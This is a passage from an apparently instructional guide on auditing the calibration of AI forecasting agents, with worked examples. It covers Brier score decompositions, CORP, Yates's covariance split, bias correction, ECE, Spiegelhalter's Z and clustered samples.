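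Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, supply what is missing:

Brier score = UNC + REL − RES + WBV − WBC

WBV is the variance of the forecasts within their bins, and it raises the score. WBC is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within the bins. It lowers the score when the higher forecasts in a bin belong to the events that happened. In the example, WBV is 0.001 and WBC is 0.004, which brings 0.202 down to 0.199.

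With wide bins, the discrepancy can be large. Stephenson and colleagues tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with only a few bins the three usual terms added up to as much as 25% more. A small discrepancy doesn't prove that the bins are harmless, because the two extra terms can cancel. When Siegert put 27 temperature forecasts into five bins, each extra term was about 0.003, but they differed by only 0.00007.

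Authors also disagree about where the leftover belongs. Stephenson and colleagues add it to the discrimination term, since a one-to-one correction of the probabilities can't easily remove it. Siegert's score differences, when computed with binned frequencies, put it in the miscalibration term. For the modified example, REL is 0.022 by Stephenson and colleagues' method, 0.019 by Siegert's, and 0.023 if the auditor keeps the 95% and 85% forecasts apart. The gaps are small here, but anyone who compares REL across publications should check which method each used. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which splits the Brier scores of language models' assessments of their own performance, prints the three-term formula with bin averages, as is common. That version is exact only when all the forecasts in each bin are equal.

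The choice of bins causes more trouble than the missing terms. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams look as if they came from different forecasters. The ten-bin diagram has a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25% because that bin contains few forecasts. Taken at face value, the spike would suggest that the forecaster badly underestimates moderate chances of rain. An auditor who can choose among such diagrams after seeing them can make an agent look better or worse.

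### The CORP method

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a procedure, CORP, that chooses the bins for the auditor. The name stands for the properties they claim for it (consistent, optimally binned and reproducible) and for the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm it uses. CORP assumes only that events given higher forecasts should not happen less often. Where the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises, the algorithm merges neighbouring forecasts until the frequencies no longer fall.

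Six invented forecasts are enough to show the steps. The auditor sorts them from lowest to highest and writes each outcome underneath:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merger | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two mergers | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

From left to right, the outcomes first drop from 1 at the 0.25 forecast to 0 at the 0.35 forecast. The algorithm merges these two forecasts and gives both their joint frequency of 0.50. The next forecast, 0.45, has an outcome of 0, which is below 0.50, so it joins the group and the frequency becomes one in three. After that the values never fall, so the algorithm stops. If a merger had lowered a group's frequency below that of its left-hand neighbour, the algorithm would have merged those two as well.

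The bottom row is the recalibrated set. The issued forecasts have a Brier score of 0.166, the recalibrated ones score 0.111, and the base rate of 50% scores 0.250. Siegert's differences therefore give a REL of 0.166 − 0.111 = 0.055 and a RES of 0.250 − 0.111 = 0.139. Neither term can be negative, and REL − RES + 0.250 equals the Brier score of the issued forecasts exactly. For the firm's 100 forecasts, CORP gives the same terms as Murphy's identity, because the frequency already rises from 20% to 70% and there is nothing to merge.

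CORP also produces the reliability diagram. Each merged group appears as a flat stretch, which is in effect a bin with limits set by the data. For rain at Niamey, the European weather centre's forecasts between 17% and 38% form one flat stretch, and it rained on 12.5% of those days. Forecasts between 40% and 81% form another, and it rained on 48% of those days. Within each stretch, a higher forecast did not indicate a higher chance of rain.

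The decomposition for Niamey shows that a poor Brier score can hide good discrimination. The European centre runs one of the world's leading forecasting systems, but its Brier score there was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the rainy season's base rate. A competing forecast based on past rainfall records scored 0.234, although its RES was only 0.032, compared with the centre's 0.044. The centre scored worse because its REL was 0.066. If both forecasts' probabilities had been corrected on the same data, the centre would have scored 0.200 and the competitor 0.212.

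Under every proper scoring rule, no other correction that keeps the forecasts in order can score better on the data used to fit it. In small samples, however, the algorithm also fits chance patterns, which makes the estimated REL too high. In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than every binning scheme they tried, at every sample size. But they simulated forecasters whose true frequencies rose with the forecast, which favoured CORP because it assumes this pattern. If an agent's 95% forecasts fail more often than its 85% ones, for instance because it gives 95% mainly when it has misread the question, CORP will merge the two and hide the problem. Plotting the raw frequencies next to the CORP curve can reveal the problem when there are enough forecasts at each value.

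For a firm with dozens of agents, separate reliability diagrams soon become unmanageable. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, suggest a single chart with one point per forecaster, plotting miscalibration (REL) against discrimination (RES). Sloping lines join points with equal Brier scores. They applied it to a solar flare forecasting contest. Trinity College Dublin had a higher RES than the Korean Space Weather Agency (0.052 against 0.035) but a worse Brier score (0.193 against 0.184), because its REL was also higher (0.034 against 0.007). An agent with high RES and high REL is the obvious candidate for recalibration, while one with low values of both is well calibrated but discriminates poorly.

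### Yates's covariance decomposition

Murphy's RES measures how far the observed frequencies lie from the base rate, but ignores the direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong therefore gets the highest possible RES. The penalty appears entirely in REL, which is 1. The high RES makes some sense, because a user who did the opposite of every forecast would never be wrong. CORP gives the same forecaster zero discrimination, because it merges all the forecasts into one group.

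Yates's decomposition keeps track of direction and needs no groups or bins:

Brier score = UNC + variance of the forecasts + (mean forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much forecasts and outcomes move together. For yes-or-no questions, it equals UNC times the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that did not. The firm's agent gave 66% on average to events that happened and 26% to the others, so the covariance is 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096. Its forecasts have a variance of 0.1536 and a mean of 42%, against a base rate of 40%. The sum is again 0.24 + 0.1536 + 0.0004 − 0.192 = 0.202.

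Unlike Murphy's decomposition, Yates's has a separate term for the squared gap between the mean forecast and the base rate. The firm can use it to find out why REL is 0.022, which could be because the agent leans towards "yes" on everything or because it is too extreme in both directions. The squared gap is only 0.0004, less than a fiftieth of REL, so the agent hardly leans at all. Lowering every forecast by two points would therefore achieve almost nothing, and the forecasts need to move towards the middle instead.

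Comparing the covariance with RES leads to the same conclusion. The two are equal for a calibrated agent. If the reliability curve is roughly straight, a covariance above RES means the forecasts spread more widely than the observed frequencies, which is overconfidence, and a covariance below RES means underconfidence. The firm's agent has a covariance of 0.096 and a RES of 0.060.

The variance of the forecasts is harder to interpret, because an agent could lower it to zero by always giving the same answer, but would then lose the covariance too. Yates therefore separates the smallest variance compatible with the agent's covariance from the excess. The smallest variance, here 0.0384, would arise if the agent had said 66% for every event that happened and 26% for every one that didn't. The remaining 0.1152 is variation unrelated to the outcomes. Not all of this excess is a fault, since recalibrating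 the forecasts to 70% and 20% would only reduce it to 0.045, and only perfect discrimination would reduce it to zero.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) regroups the formula into three non-negative terms: the squared difference between the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, a measure of how far the correlation between forecasts and outcomes falls short of 1, and the lean. For the firm's agent, they are 0.0096, 0.192 and 0.0004. All three are zero for a perfect forecaster, which makes this version attractive for teaching, but it can mislead as a diagnosis of calibration. Recalibrating the agent improves its Brier score to 0.180 but raises the standard-deviation term from 0.0096 to 0.060, because calibrated forecasts of uncertain events vary less than the outcomes do. Shrinking that term alone would push the agent back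 towards overconfidence.

### When the questions are mixed

All these decompositions assume that "yes" means the same kind of thing in every question, as it does in rain forecasts. A firm that forecasts rate cuts, tariff bills and share indices can choose which outcome to call "yes" in each question, since "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" are equivalent.

Suppose somebody rewords the 60 questions that the agent put at 10%, so that each asks about the opposite. The agent now gives these events 90%, and 48 of the 60 happen. Together with the 40 questions left alone, all 100 forecasts stand at 90% and 76 of the events happen. No forecast has become better or worse, and the Brier score is still 0.202. The terms have changed a good deal:

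| | UNC | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.2400 | 0.0220 | 0.0600 | 0.202 |
| 60 questions reversed | 0.1824 | 0.0196 | 0.0000 | 0.202 |

After the rewording, the agent appears to have no discrimination because it gives the same answer to every question. Under the original wording, its RES came from separating "yes" from "no", and the question writers decided which outcome counted as "yes". Two firms with identical agents could publish very different values of RES because one tends to ask whether bills will pass and the other asks whether they will fail.

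Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, met this problem in a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, with questions ranging from elections to disease counts. As a partial remedy, they discuss wording every question so that "yes" means a change in the status quo. This suits questions about wars and resignations, but doesn't help with a question that asks which of several ranges a share index will end in.

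Their general remedy is to average over the possible labellings. A program randomly shuffles the answers to each question (for a yes-or-no question, it swaps yes and no with probability one half) and computes the terms for that labelling. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The Brier score is the same in every round, and only its split among the terms changes. Merkle and Hartman used 100 rounds. In a separate check, they found that averages over 50 rounds generally agreed with averages over 500 to two decimal places.

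For yes-or-no questions, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer. The auditor enters every question twice, once as written and once negated, and gives each entry half the weight. The firm's 100 questions then have as many forecasts at 90% as at 10%, and the events occur 76% and 24% of the time, respectively. The base rate is 50%, so UNC is 0.25. REL is 0.0196 and RES is 0.0676. The averages over random labellings of these questions are within about 0.003 of each figure.

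This remedy makes the base rate meaningless. Merkle and Hartman call it artificial, and with yes-or-no questions it always tends towards 50%. The averaging also hides any lean towards "yes". In the original wording, the agent's 90% forecasts were too high by 20 points and its 10% forecasts too low by 10. After averaging, both are off by 14 points. Averaging would also hide the fault in an agent that systematically overrates the chance of dramatic events, so the firm should also compute the terms with "yes" meaning a change in the status quo wherever its questions allow.

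The method extends to questions with more than two answers. Merkle and Hartman add up the squared errors over all the answers. If some questions have two answers and others five, they add dummy answers with a probability of zero so that every question has the same number. Where the answers have an order, such as ranges of inflation, they score the cumulative probabilities, so a forecast that puts most of its probability next to the right range gets partial credit.

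They applied all this to four forecasting systems that had answered the same 76 questions:

| System | Brier score | RES | REL | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.442 |

System 1 had the worst Brier score, the highest RES and the lowest covariance. Forecasts that sort events well but stay too close together would produce this combination. The covariance is below RES in all four systems, which is an inconclusive sign of underconfidence because small groups of forecasts also inflate RES. Merkle and Hartman favour system 2. The 90% interval for its lead over system 3 in RES runs from 0.003 to 0.050. That interval covers only the variation between random labellings, not the variation from which 76 questions the tournament happened to ask, so the lead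 is less certain than it appears.

The results still depend on bin width. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 5% instead of the nearest 10% raised both the miscalibration and discrimination terms for system 2 by about 0.02. The differences between systems changed by less than 0.01.

### Weighting daily updates

The tournament also required a new forecast every day, and questions stayed open for 118 days on average. A simple average over all daily forecasts would give the longest questions the most weight. Suppose one question is open for 10 days and another for 190, and an agent says 90% every day on both. Only the event in the short question happens. The agent's daily score is 0.01 on the short question and 0.81 on the long one, and the average over all 200 forecasts is 0.77.

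The tournament averaged in two steps, first over the days of each question and then over the questions. The two questions then count equally and the result is 0.41. This amounts to giving each daily forecast a weight of

1 ÷ (number of questions × days the question was open)

Merkle and Hartman show that Murphy's and Yates's decompositions remain valid with such weights, provided the auditor uses them everywhere. A bin's size becomes the sum of its forecasts' weights, and its frequency becomes the weighted share of those forecasts that came true. In the example, 5% of the forecasts at 90% came true by a plain count, but the weighted share is 50%, which is the sensible figure because one of the two events happened. Even with weights, 200 daily forecasts on two questions provide evidence from only two outcomes.

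The method needs every agent to forecast the same questions on the same days. If an agent has gaps, the firm can restrict the comparison to the days and questions that all agents covered.

### Which version to use

The firm should decide which outcome counts as "yes" before it computes anything, and record that choice with the question. For a single kind of event, such as rate cuts, the natural wording works and the base rate is meaningful. For a mixed set, the firm should report terms averaged over labellings, and add the status quo version for the questions that have one. If agents update their forecasts, the firm should also apply the two-step weights at this stage.

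CORP is the best default for splitting the score, since agents rarely repeat the same probability and nobody can tune the result by choosing bins. When an agent uses only a few values, each many times, Murphy's formula without bins is enough, and readers can check it by hand. Binned terms are useful mainly for comparison with older publications, and they should be reported with the bin limits and the leftover.

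Yates's version is worth reporting alongside either of them. It takes one line in a spreadsheet and shows whether an agent leans towards "yes", which REL can't distinguish from overconfidence. If outcomes are labelled "yes" or "no" at random, the lean disappears by construction, so the firm should compute it only where "yes" has a fixed meaning.

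## Telling miscalibration from sampling error

The firm's agent had a REL of 0.022 on its 100 settled forecasts. Before correcting anything, the firm needs to know whether a calibrated agent could have got the same figure by chance. Of 40 events that each have a 90% chance, 36 should happen on average, but the actual number will usually be a little higher or lower. REL squares the gaps between the forecast and actual frequencies, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated agent has a positive REL on average.

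### The REL of a calibrated agent

Suppose that n of the agent's N forecasts share the probability p, and that p is correct. The observed frequency f then varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is also the expected value of (p − f)². REL gives the group a weight of n/N, so n cancels and the group contributes p(1 − p)/N. Adding up the groups gives

Expected REL = sum of p(1 − p) over the groups ÷ N

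The amount a group adds to the expected REL doesn't depend on how many forecasts it holds, so the expected REL grows with the number of different probabilities the agent uses. The firm's agent uses two, 90% and 10%, so its expected REL if calibrated is (0.09 + 0.09)/100 = 0.0018, and its actual REL is twelve times as high.

A perfectly calibrated agent that spreads 100 forecasts evenly over ten values (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) would have a REL of about 0.017 on average (the sum of p(1 − p) over the ten values, 1.675, divided by 100), with a standard deviation of about 0.008. A REL of 0.022 would therefore be unremarkable for an agent with this spread of forecasts. The expected value falls to 0.005 with 350 forecasts and to 0.0017 with 1,000. Ranking agents by REL therefore favours those that have answered more questions and those that use fewer distinct probabilities.

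### Correcting the bias

The same noise affects the other two terms. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) explains that the usual formulas overestimate REL and underestimate UNC. They usually overestimate RES too, because chance scatters the observed frequencies around the base rate. They underestimate RES on average only if the outcomes within each group are nearly certain.

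The bias in RES matters to a firm that plans to recalibrate. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (Bröcker, 2011) shows that the usual decomposition overestimates how good an agent's score could be after recalibration. In the extreme case of the calibrated agent with ten values, replacing its forecasts with the observed frequencies would appear to improve its Brier score by 0.017 on average, but would worsen its score on new questions by about the same amount, because the changes would be pure noise.

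Ferro and Fricker's correction estimates the noise in each group from the data and subtracts it:

Corrected REL = REL − (1/N) × sum of f(1 − f) × n/(n − 1)

The sum runs over groups with at least two forecasts. The auditor subtracts the same amount from RES, then adds UNC/(N − 1) to both RES and UNC. The Brier score does not change. For the firm's agent, the results are:

| | UNC | REL | RES | Brier score |
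|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formulas | 0.2400 | 0.0220 | 0.0600 | 0.202 |
| Corrected | 0.2424 | 0.0182 | 0.0586 | 0.202 |

Most of the REL survives. The estimated score after ideal recalibration, which is UNC minus RES, rises from 0.180 to 0.184.

Ferro and Fricker also proved that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. In a group with a single forecast, for example, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, whatever the true probability, so the data contain no information about how far chance has moved it. Also, if the rows are independent draws, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in the probabilities of the possible rows, whereas the true REL involves dividing by the share of forecasts in each group. No polynomial can reproduce that division for every set of probabilities.

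A correction also has a price, since the estimated noise is itself noisy. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measured this on artificial forecasts for which he knew the true terms. His forecaster used six probabilities and was right about five of them, but said 100% for events that had a 55% chance. He drew 250 forecasts, computed the terms, and repeated this 100 times:

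| | True value | Average error, usual | Average error, corrected | Variance, usual | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.0338 | +0.0032 | −0.0012 | 0.000154 | 0.000155 |
| RES | 0.0292 | +0.0032 | −0.0003 | 0.000071 | 0.000072 |

The correction removed most of the bias and raised the variance by only 1–2%, so the average squared error fell for both terms. For UNC, where the bias was already tiny, the squared error rose slightly. Siegert does not see the added variance as an argument against the correction, and he doubts that it occurs in every setting. The bias was much smaller than the sampling error. The standard deviation of REL was about 0.012, over a third of REL's true value.

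The firm has only one sample, so it can't measure the variance by repeated sampling. Siegert's method estimates the variance from that one sample. It calculates how much each term would change if the counts in each group changed slightly, and combines this with how much those counts vary by chance. Intervals of two standard deviations either side of the estimate contained the true value in 91 to 97 of the 100 trials.

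He then applied the method to ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5 degrees above normal. With over 3,000 forecasts in ten bins, REL was 0.0009. The correction lowered it to 0.0004, with a standard deviation of about 0.00045. More than half of the apparent miscalibration was bias, and the rest could have been due to chance.

Corrected REL can be negative, even though true REL cannot. Siegert suggests shrinking the correction just enough to keep every term within its possible range. That is sensible for a single published figure, but an auditor who averages corrected REL over many agents should leave the negative values in, because removing them brings back the upward bias.

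### Expected calibration error

AI papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. For the firm's agent, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

ECE has the same bias, and it shrinks more slowly. For a calibrated agent, doubling the number of forecasts halves REL, but halving ECE takes four times as many forecasts. If the agent spreads its forecasts over ten values, its ECE averages about 10 points with 100 forecasts, 5 points with 350 and 3 points with 1,000. On 287 questions, the size of Wang and colleagues' set, it would be about 6 points. An ECE of 6 points on so few questions therefore doesn't show that an agent is miscalibrated.

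Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions each time. The usual 15 equally wide bins systematically gave large calibration errors, measured with a version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. The bias was largest for the best-calibrated models, so it narrows the measured differences between good and bad ones. It also affected the choice between three recalibration methods for each of ten models. Choosing by the standard measure gave the best method for three models, while choosing by a less biased measure gave it for seven. The less biased measure puts equal numbers of forecasts in each bin and uses the largest number of bins for which the observed frequencies still rise with the forecasts.

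Using very few bins reduces noise but can hide real errors. Suppose events forecast at 81% happen 90% of the time and events forecast at 89% happen 80% of the time. If both kinds are equally common and share a bin, the average forecast and the frequency are both 85%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found this with an image classifier tested on 25,000 pictures. Its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

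Kumar and colleagues also examined the corrected estimate of squared calibration error, which uses the same formula as the corrected REL. The number of forecasts needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only with its square root with the correction. Going from 10 bins to 40 would take four times as many forecasts without the correction and twice as many with it.

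*V-ECE* (2026) also avoids the upward bias, by fitting a correction on some of the forecasts and measuring how much it improves the score on others. Chance patterns in the first set don't recur in the second, so a poor correction lowers the estimate instead of raising it. The estimate can therefore miss real miscalibration when the first set is small.

### Simulating a calibrated agent

The most direct test of calibration is to simulate outcomes from the agent's own probabilities. For each of the firm's 100 forecasts, a program draws a random "yes" or "no" with the stated probability, then computes REL for the whole set, and repeats this many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as high as the real one. For the firm's agent, a REL of 0.022 or more would occur about 6 times in 100,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For the agent with ten values,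 it would occur roughly one time in five.

This test needs no formula for the bias, because the simulated values contain the same bias as the real one. It works equally well for ECE and for CORP's REL, provided the program runs every step on each simulated set, including the merging of neighbouring forecasts.

The same simulations also give error bars for the reliability diagram. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars, which show the range in which each observed frequency would probably fall if the forecasts were calibrated. If the firm's agent were calibrated, between 32 and 39 of the 40 events it forecast at 90% would happen in about 97% of samples, so the bar at that point runs from 80% to 97.5%. The bar at 10% runs from about 3% to 18%. The observed frequencies of 70% and 20% both lie outside their bars, the second only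 slightly.

Each bar in a diagram covers only its own point. With ten separate 95% bars, a calibrated agent has a 40% chance of missing at least one. Testing many groups or repeating a test every month raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

Dimitriadis and colleagues offer two kinds of band for CORP diagrams. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and shows where the curve could be if the agent were calibrated, which helps to decide whether the agent is miscalibrated. A confidence band lies around the agent's own curve and shows where its true frequencies could be, and therefore how large the miscalibration could be. To compute the confidence band, the program draws outcomes from the recalibrated probabilities instead of the stated ones.

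### Spiegelhalter's Z

Spiegelhalter's Z, a test from 1986, needs no bins and fits in a spreadsheet. It is still widely used and rests on a different way of splitting the Brier score:

(y − p)² = (y − p)(1 − 2p) + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on the forecast. Averaged over all forecasts, it is the Brier score the agent should expect if its probabilities are right. The term before it averages zero for a calibrated agent, apart from chance. Dividing its sum by its standard deviation gives

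Z = sum of (y − p)(1 − 2p) ÷ √(sum of (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p))

If the agent is calibrated and has enough forecasts, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time. The formula on calzone's software documentation page, *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test*, is missing the square root, so anyone copying it from there should add the root.

For the firm's agent, 28 of the 40 events at 90% happened instead of the expected 36, which contributes (−8) × (−0.8) = 6.4 to the top of the fraction. Of the 60 events at 10%, 12 happened instead of 6, which contributes 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Every forecast adds 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.0576 to the sum under the root, so

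Z = 11.2 ÷ √5.76 = 4.67

The agent's own probabilities implied a Brier score of 0.09, but it scored 0.202. A positive Z means the score is worse than the probabilities implied, which usually indicates overconfidence. Because this agent was always 90% sure of one side or the other, Z here depends only on the number of surprises. Its probabilities implied about 10 surprises in 100 forecasts, and it had 24.

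The normal distribution is only an approximation when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. It gives a chance of about 1.5 in a million for a Z this high, whereas an exact calculation gives about 40 in a million. The difference does not matter here, but with a few dozen forecasts and a Z near 2 it could change the conclusion, so the auditor should get the p-value by simulation.

Z can also miss miscalibration. It gives no weight to forecasts of 50%, and overconfidence in some forecasts can cancel underconfidence in others. Suppose an agent gives 50 events a 90% chance, of which 40 happen, and another 50 a 10% chance, of which none happen. All its probabilities are 10 points too high, but Z is exactly zero. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes that the test assesses calibration only globally, and proposes a weighted version.

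A simple test for lean catches the fault in this example:

Lean statistic = sum of (y − p) ÷ √(sum of p(1 − p))

The statistic is −3.3 for the leaning agent and −0.7 for the firm's, which confirms that the firm's agent is too extreme but doesn't favour "yes". Like Yates's version of lean, it is meaningful only where "yes" has a fixed meaning.

The likelihood ratio test in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) checks for both faults at once by fitting a correction with two parameters, one that shifts all the forecasts and one that makes them more or less extreme. It then divides the probability of the observed outcomes under the corrected forecasts by their probability under the original ones. Twice the logarithm of this ratio is 17.6 for the firm's agent, whereas for a calibrated agent with a large record it would exceed 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

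### What a passed test shows

A calibration test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the agent is calibrated. If they don't, the agent may be calibrated, or the sample may be too small to reveal miscalibration. Suppose an agent has made 20 forecasts at 80% and 16 of the events happened. The observed frequency matches the forecast exactly, but the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 56% to 94%. If 160 of 200 events had happened, the interval would run from about 74% to 85%, which would rule out errors much above 6 points.

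*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* evaluates forecasts of whether repeated experiments would confirm the original findings. One statistical method passed Spiegelhalter's test on 18 studies in experimental economics (p = 0.25) but failed it on 21 studies in the social sciences (p < 0.0001). About 20 questions can therefore be enough to expose severe miscalibration, though passing on one such set is weak evidence of how a method would do elsewhere.

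A forecaster can also pass a calibration test because its errors in different groups cancel out. The agent behind the firm's 80% forecast was right on average, but its forecasts were three standard errors too low on central bank questions and three too high on legislative ones. A test on the pooled record cannot detect this, however many forecasts it includes.

Failing a calibration test can also mislead. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, because no real forecaster is perfectly calibrated. An agent whose 80% forecasts come true 79% of the time will fail the test given enough forecasts, though a one-point gap would change few decisions.

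Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, propose putting the burden of proof on the claim that an agent is calibrated. The auditor chooses a tolerable error, say 5 points, and assumes the agent is off by more than that unless the data rule it out. Their method draws a band that contains the whole true calibration curve with, for example, 95% confidence, assuming only that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen. If the band stays within 5 points of the diagonal over a range of forecasts, the auditor can conclude that the agent is calibrated to within 5 points in that range.

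They applied their band to predictions of low birth weight. The standard Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups the forecasts and compares expected with observed counts, clearly rejected calibration. But the band included the diagonal everywhere and showed very good calibration for small probabilities, the range that mattered most.

The drawback is that the bands need at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow. A firm with a few hundred forecasts can apply the same logic to a single probability, by checking whether the confidence interval for its 80% forecasts lies entirely within the tolerance.

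### Questions that depend on each other

All the figures so far assume that the forecasts are independent, as do Siegert's variances and the bands for CORP diagrams. Forecasts on policy are often not independent. If the firm asks five questions about the same tariff negotiation, one unexpected walkout can turn all five forecasts into misses, so a single surprise appears in the record as five errors.

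The strength of this effect depends on the correlation ρ between the errors y − p within a cluster of related questions. Suppose each error has variance v. The variance of the sum of five errors consists of five variances and 20 covariances, which makes 5v + 20ρv = 5v(1 + 4ρ). For clusters of m forecasts, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing by it gives the number of independent forecasts that would carry the same information:

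Effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 300 forecasts in 60 clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.4 within clusters, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 2.6, or about 115, where 2.6 is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.4. Standard errors are about 1.6 (√2.6) times as large as they would be for 300 independent questions.

Suppose the firm's 100 forecasts formed 20 clusters of this kind, each with five equal forecasts. Z would fall from 4.67 to 2.9, which is still strong evidence of miscalibration. An initial Z of 2.5 would fall to 1.55, well within the range of chance.

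The formula is exact for an average over equal clusters, but only a guide for REL. If a cluster's five forecasts all fall in one bin, an unexpected result that affects all five moves that bin's observed frequency a long way and raises REL. If they fall in five different bins, the expected REL does not change, but several points in the reliability diagram move together, which can look like systematic miscalibration.

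The auditor doesn't need to know ρ to allow for clusters in Spiegelhalter's test. It is enough to add up (y − p)(1 − 2p) within each cluster and use these totals in place of single forecasts:

Clustered Z = sum of the totals ÷ √(sum of the squared totals)

The cluster totals already reflect any correlation within clusters. This method works reasonably well with 60 clusters, but with ten the estimated spread is too uncertain for the normal distribution to apply.

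The usual way to compute confidence intervals is the bootstrap. A program draws rows at random from the record, with replacement, until it has a new record of the same size, and then computes the quantity of interest. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the forecasts are clustered, the program has to draw whole clusters instead of single rows. It draws 60 times from the 60 clusters, with replacement, and keeps all five forecasts from each cluster drawn. Drawing single rows would treat the 300 forecasts as independent and make the intervals too narrow.

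Resampling by cluster suits the Brier score, the lean, and the frequency at a given probability, but not uncorrected REL or ECE, because each resampled record adds noise to the noise already in the original record. Neither REL nor ECE can be negative, so their intervals almost never reach zero, and an interval above zero is not evidence of miscalibration.

The firm should give each row a cluster label when it writes the question, using a rule such as "same negotiation" or "same central bank meeting". Daily updates of one forecast always belong to the same cluster, as do several personas' answers to one question. Questions about share prices over overlapping months may need one cluster per calendar quarter, in which case two years of forecasts give only eight clusters, even if they fill hundreds of rows.

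### How much data an audit needs

The table at the end gives approximate figures for an agent that spreads independent forecasts evenly over ten values from 5% to 95%. The first three columns after the sample size describe a calibrated agent, whose measured REL would exceed the "REL limit" only 5% of the time. The last two columns give the smallest errors that a test at the 5% level would detect four times in five, first for an average bias over all forecasts and then for an error in the 80% range alone, if a tenth of the forecasts fall there. When questions are clustered, the correct row is the one for the effective sample size, so the 300 forecasts in 60 clusters belong near the top. Comparing two agents on the same questions requires a separate calculation.

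A test for a specific fault needs fewer forecasts than one for miscalibration of any shape. Detecting a lean of 2 points takes about 3,300 independent questions. Roelofs and colleagues simulated general tests based on binned calibration error. They needed more than 10,000 forecasts to detect a miscalibration of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. A firm with a few hundred settled questions can therefore find gross overconfidence or a strong lean, but it can't verify that events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time rather than 75%.

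| Independent forecasts | Average REL | REL limit | Average ECE (points) | Detectable lean (points) | Detectable error at 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 10 | 11.5 | over 40 |
| 350 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0032 | 3 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |

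## Breaking scores down by group without overfitting

The firm has few forecasts, and splitting them by agent, persona, regime and information source leaves even fewer in each group. It still has to split them, because errors in different groups can cancel out, as they did for the agent that made the December forecast.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose an agent gives each of 200 events a 70% chance. Of the 100 that concern central banks, 90 happen, and of the 100 that concern legislation, 50 happen. In total, 140 of the 200 events happen, which is 70%, so the pooled REL is zero. Within each group the forecasts are off by 20 points, so each group has a REL of 0.04.

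The agent's Brier score on these questions is 0.21. If it had said 90% for central banks and 50% for legislation, it would have scored 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.17. The pooled decomposition does not show this possible 0.04 improvement, because it treats all 70% forecasts alike.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found errors of this kind in a system that estimates the probability that Qwen3-8B's answers are correct. They had already corrected the estimates topic by topic. On computer security questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model had compared several plausible answers in its written reasoning, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The weaker group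 had 34 answers, a count inferred from the percentages. Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from many topics and confidence ranges, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

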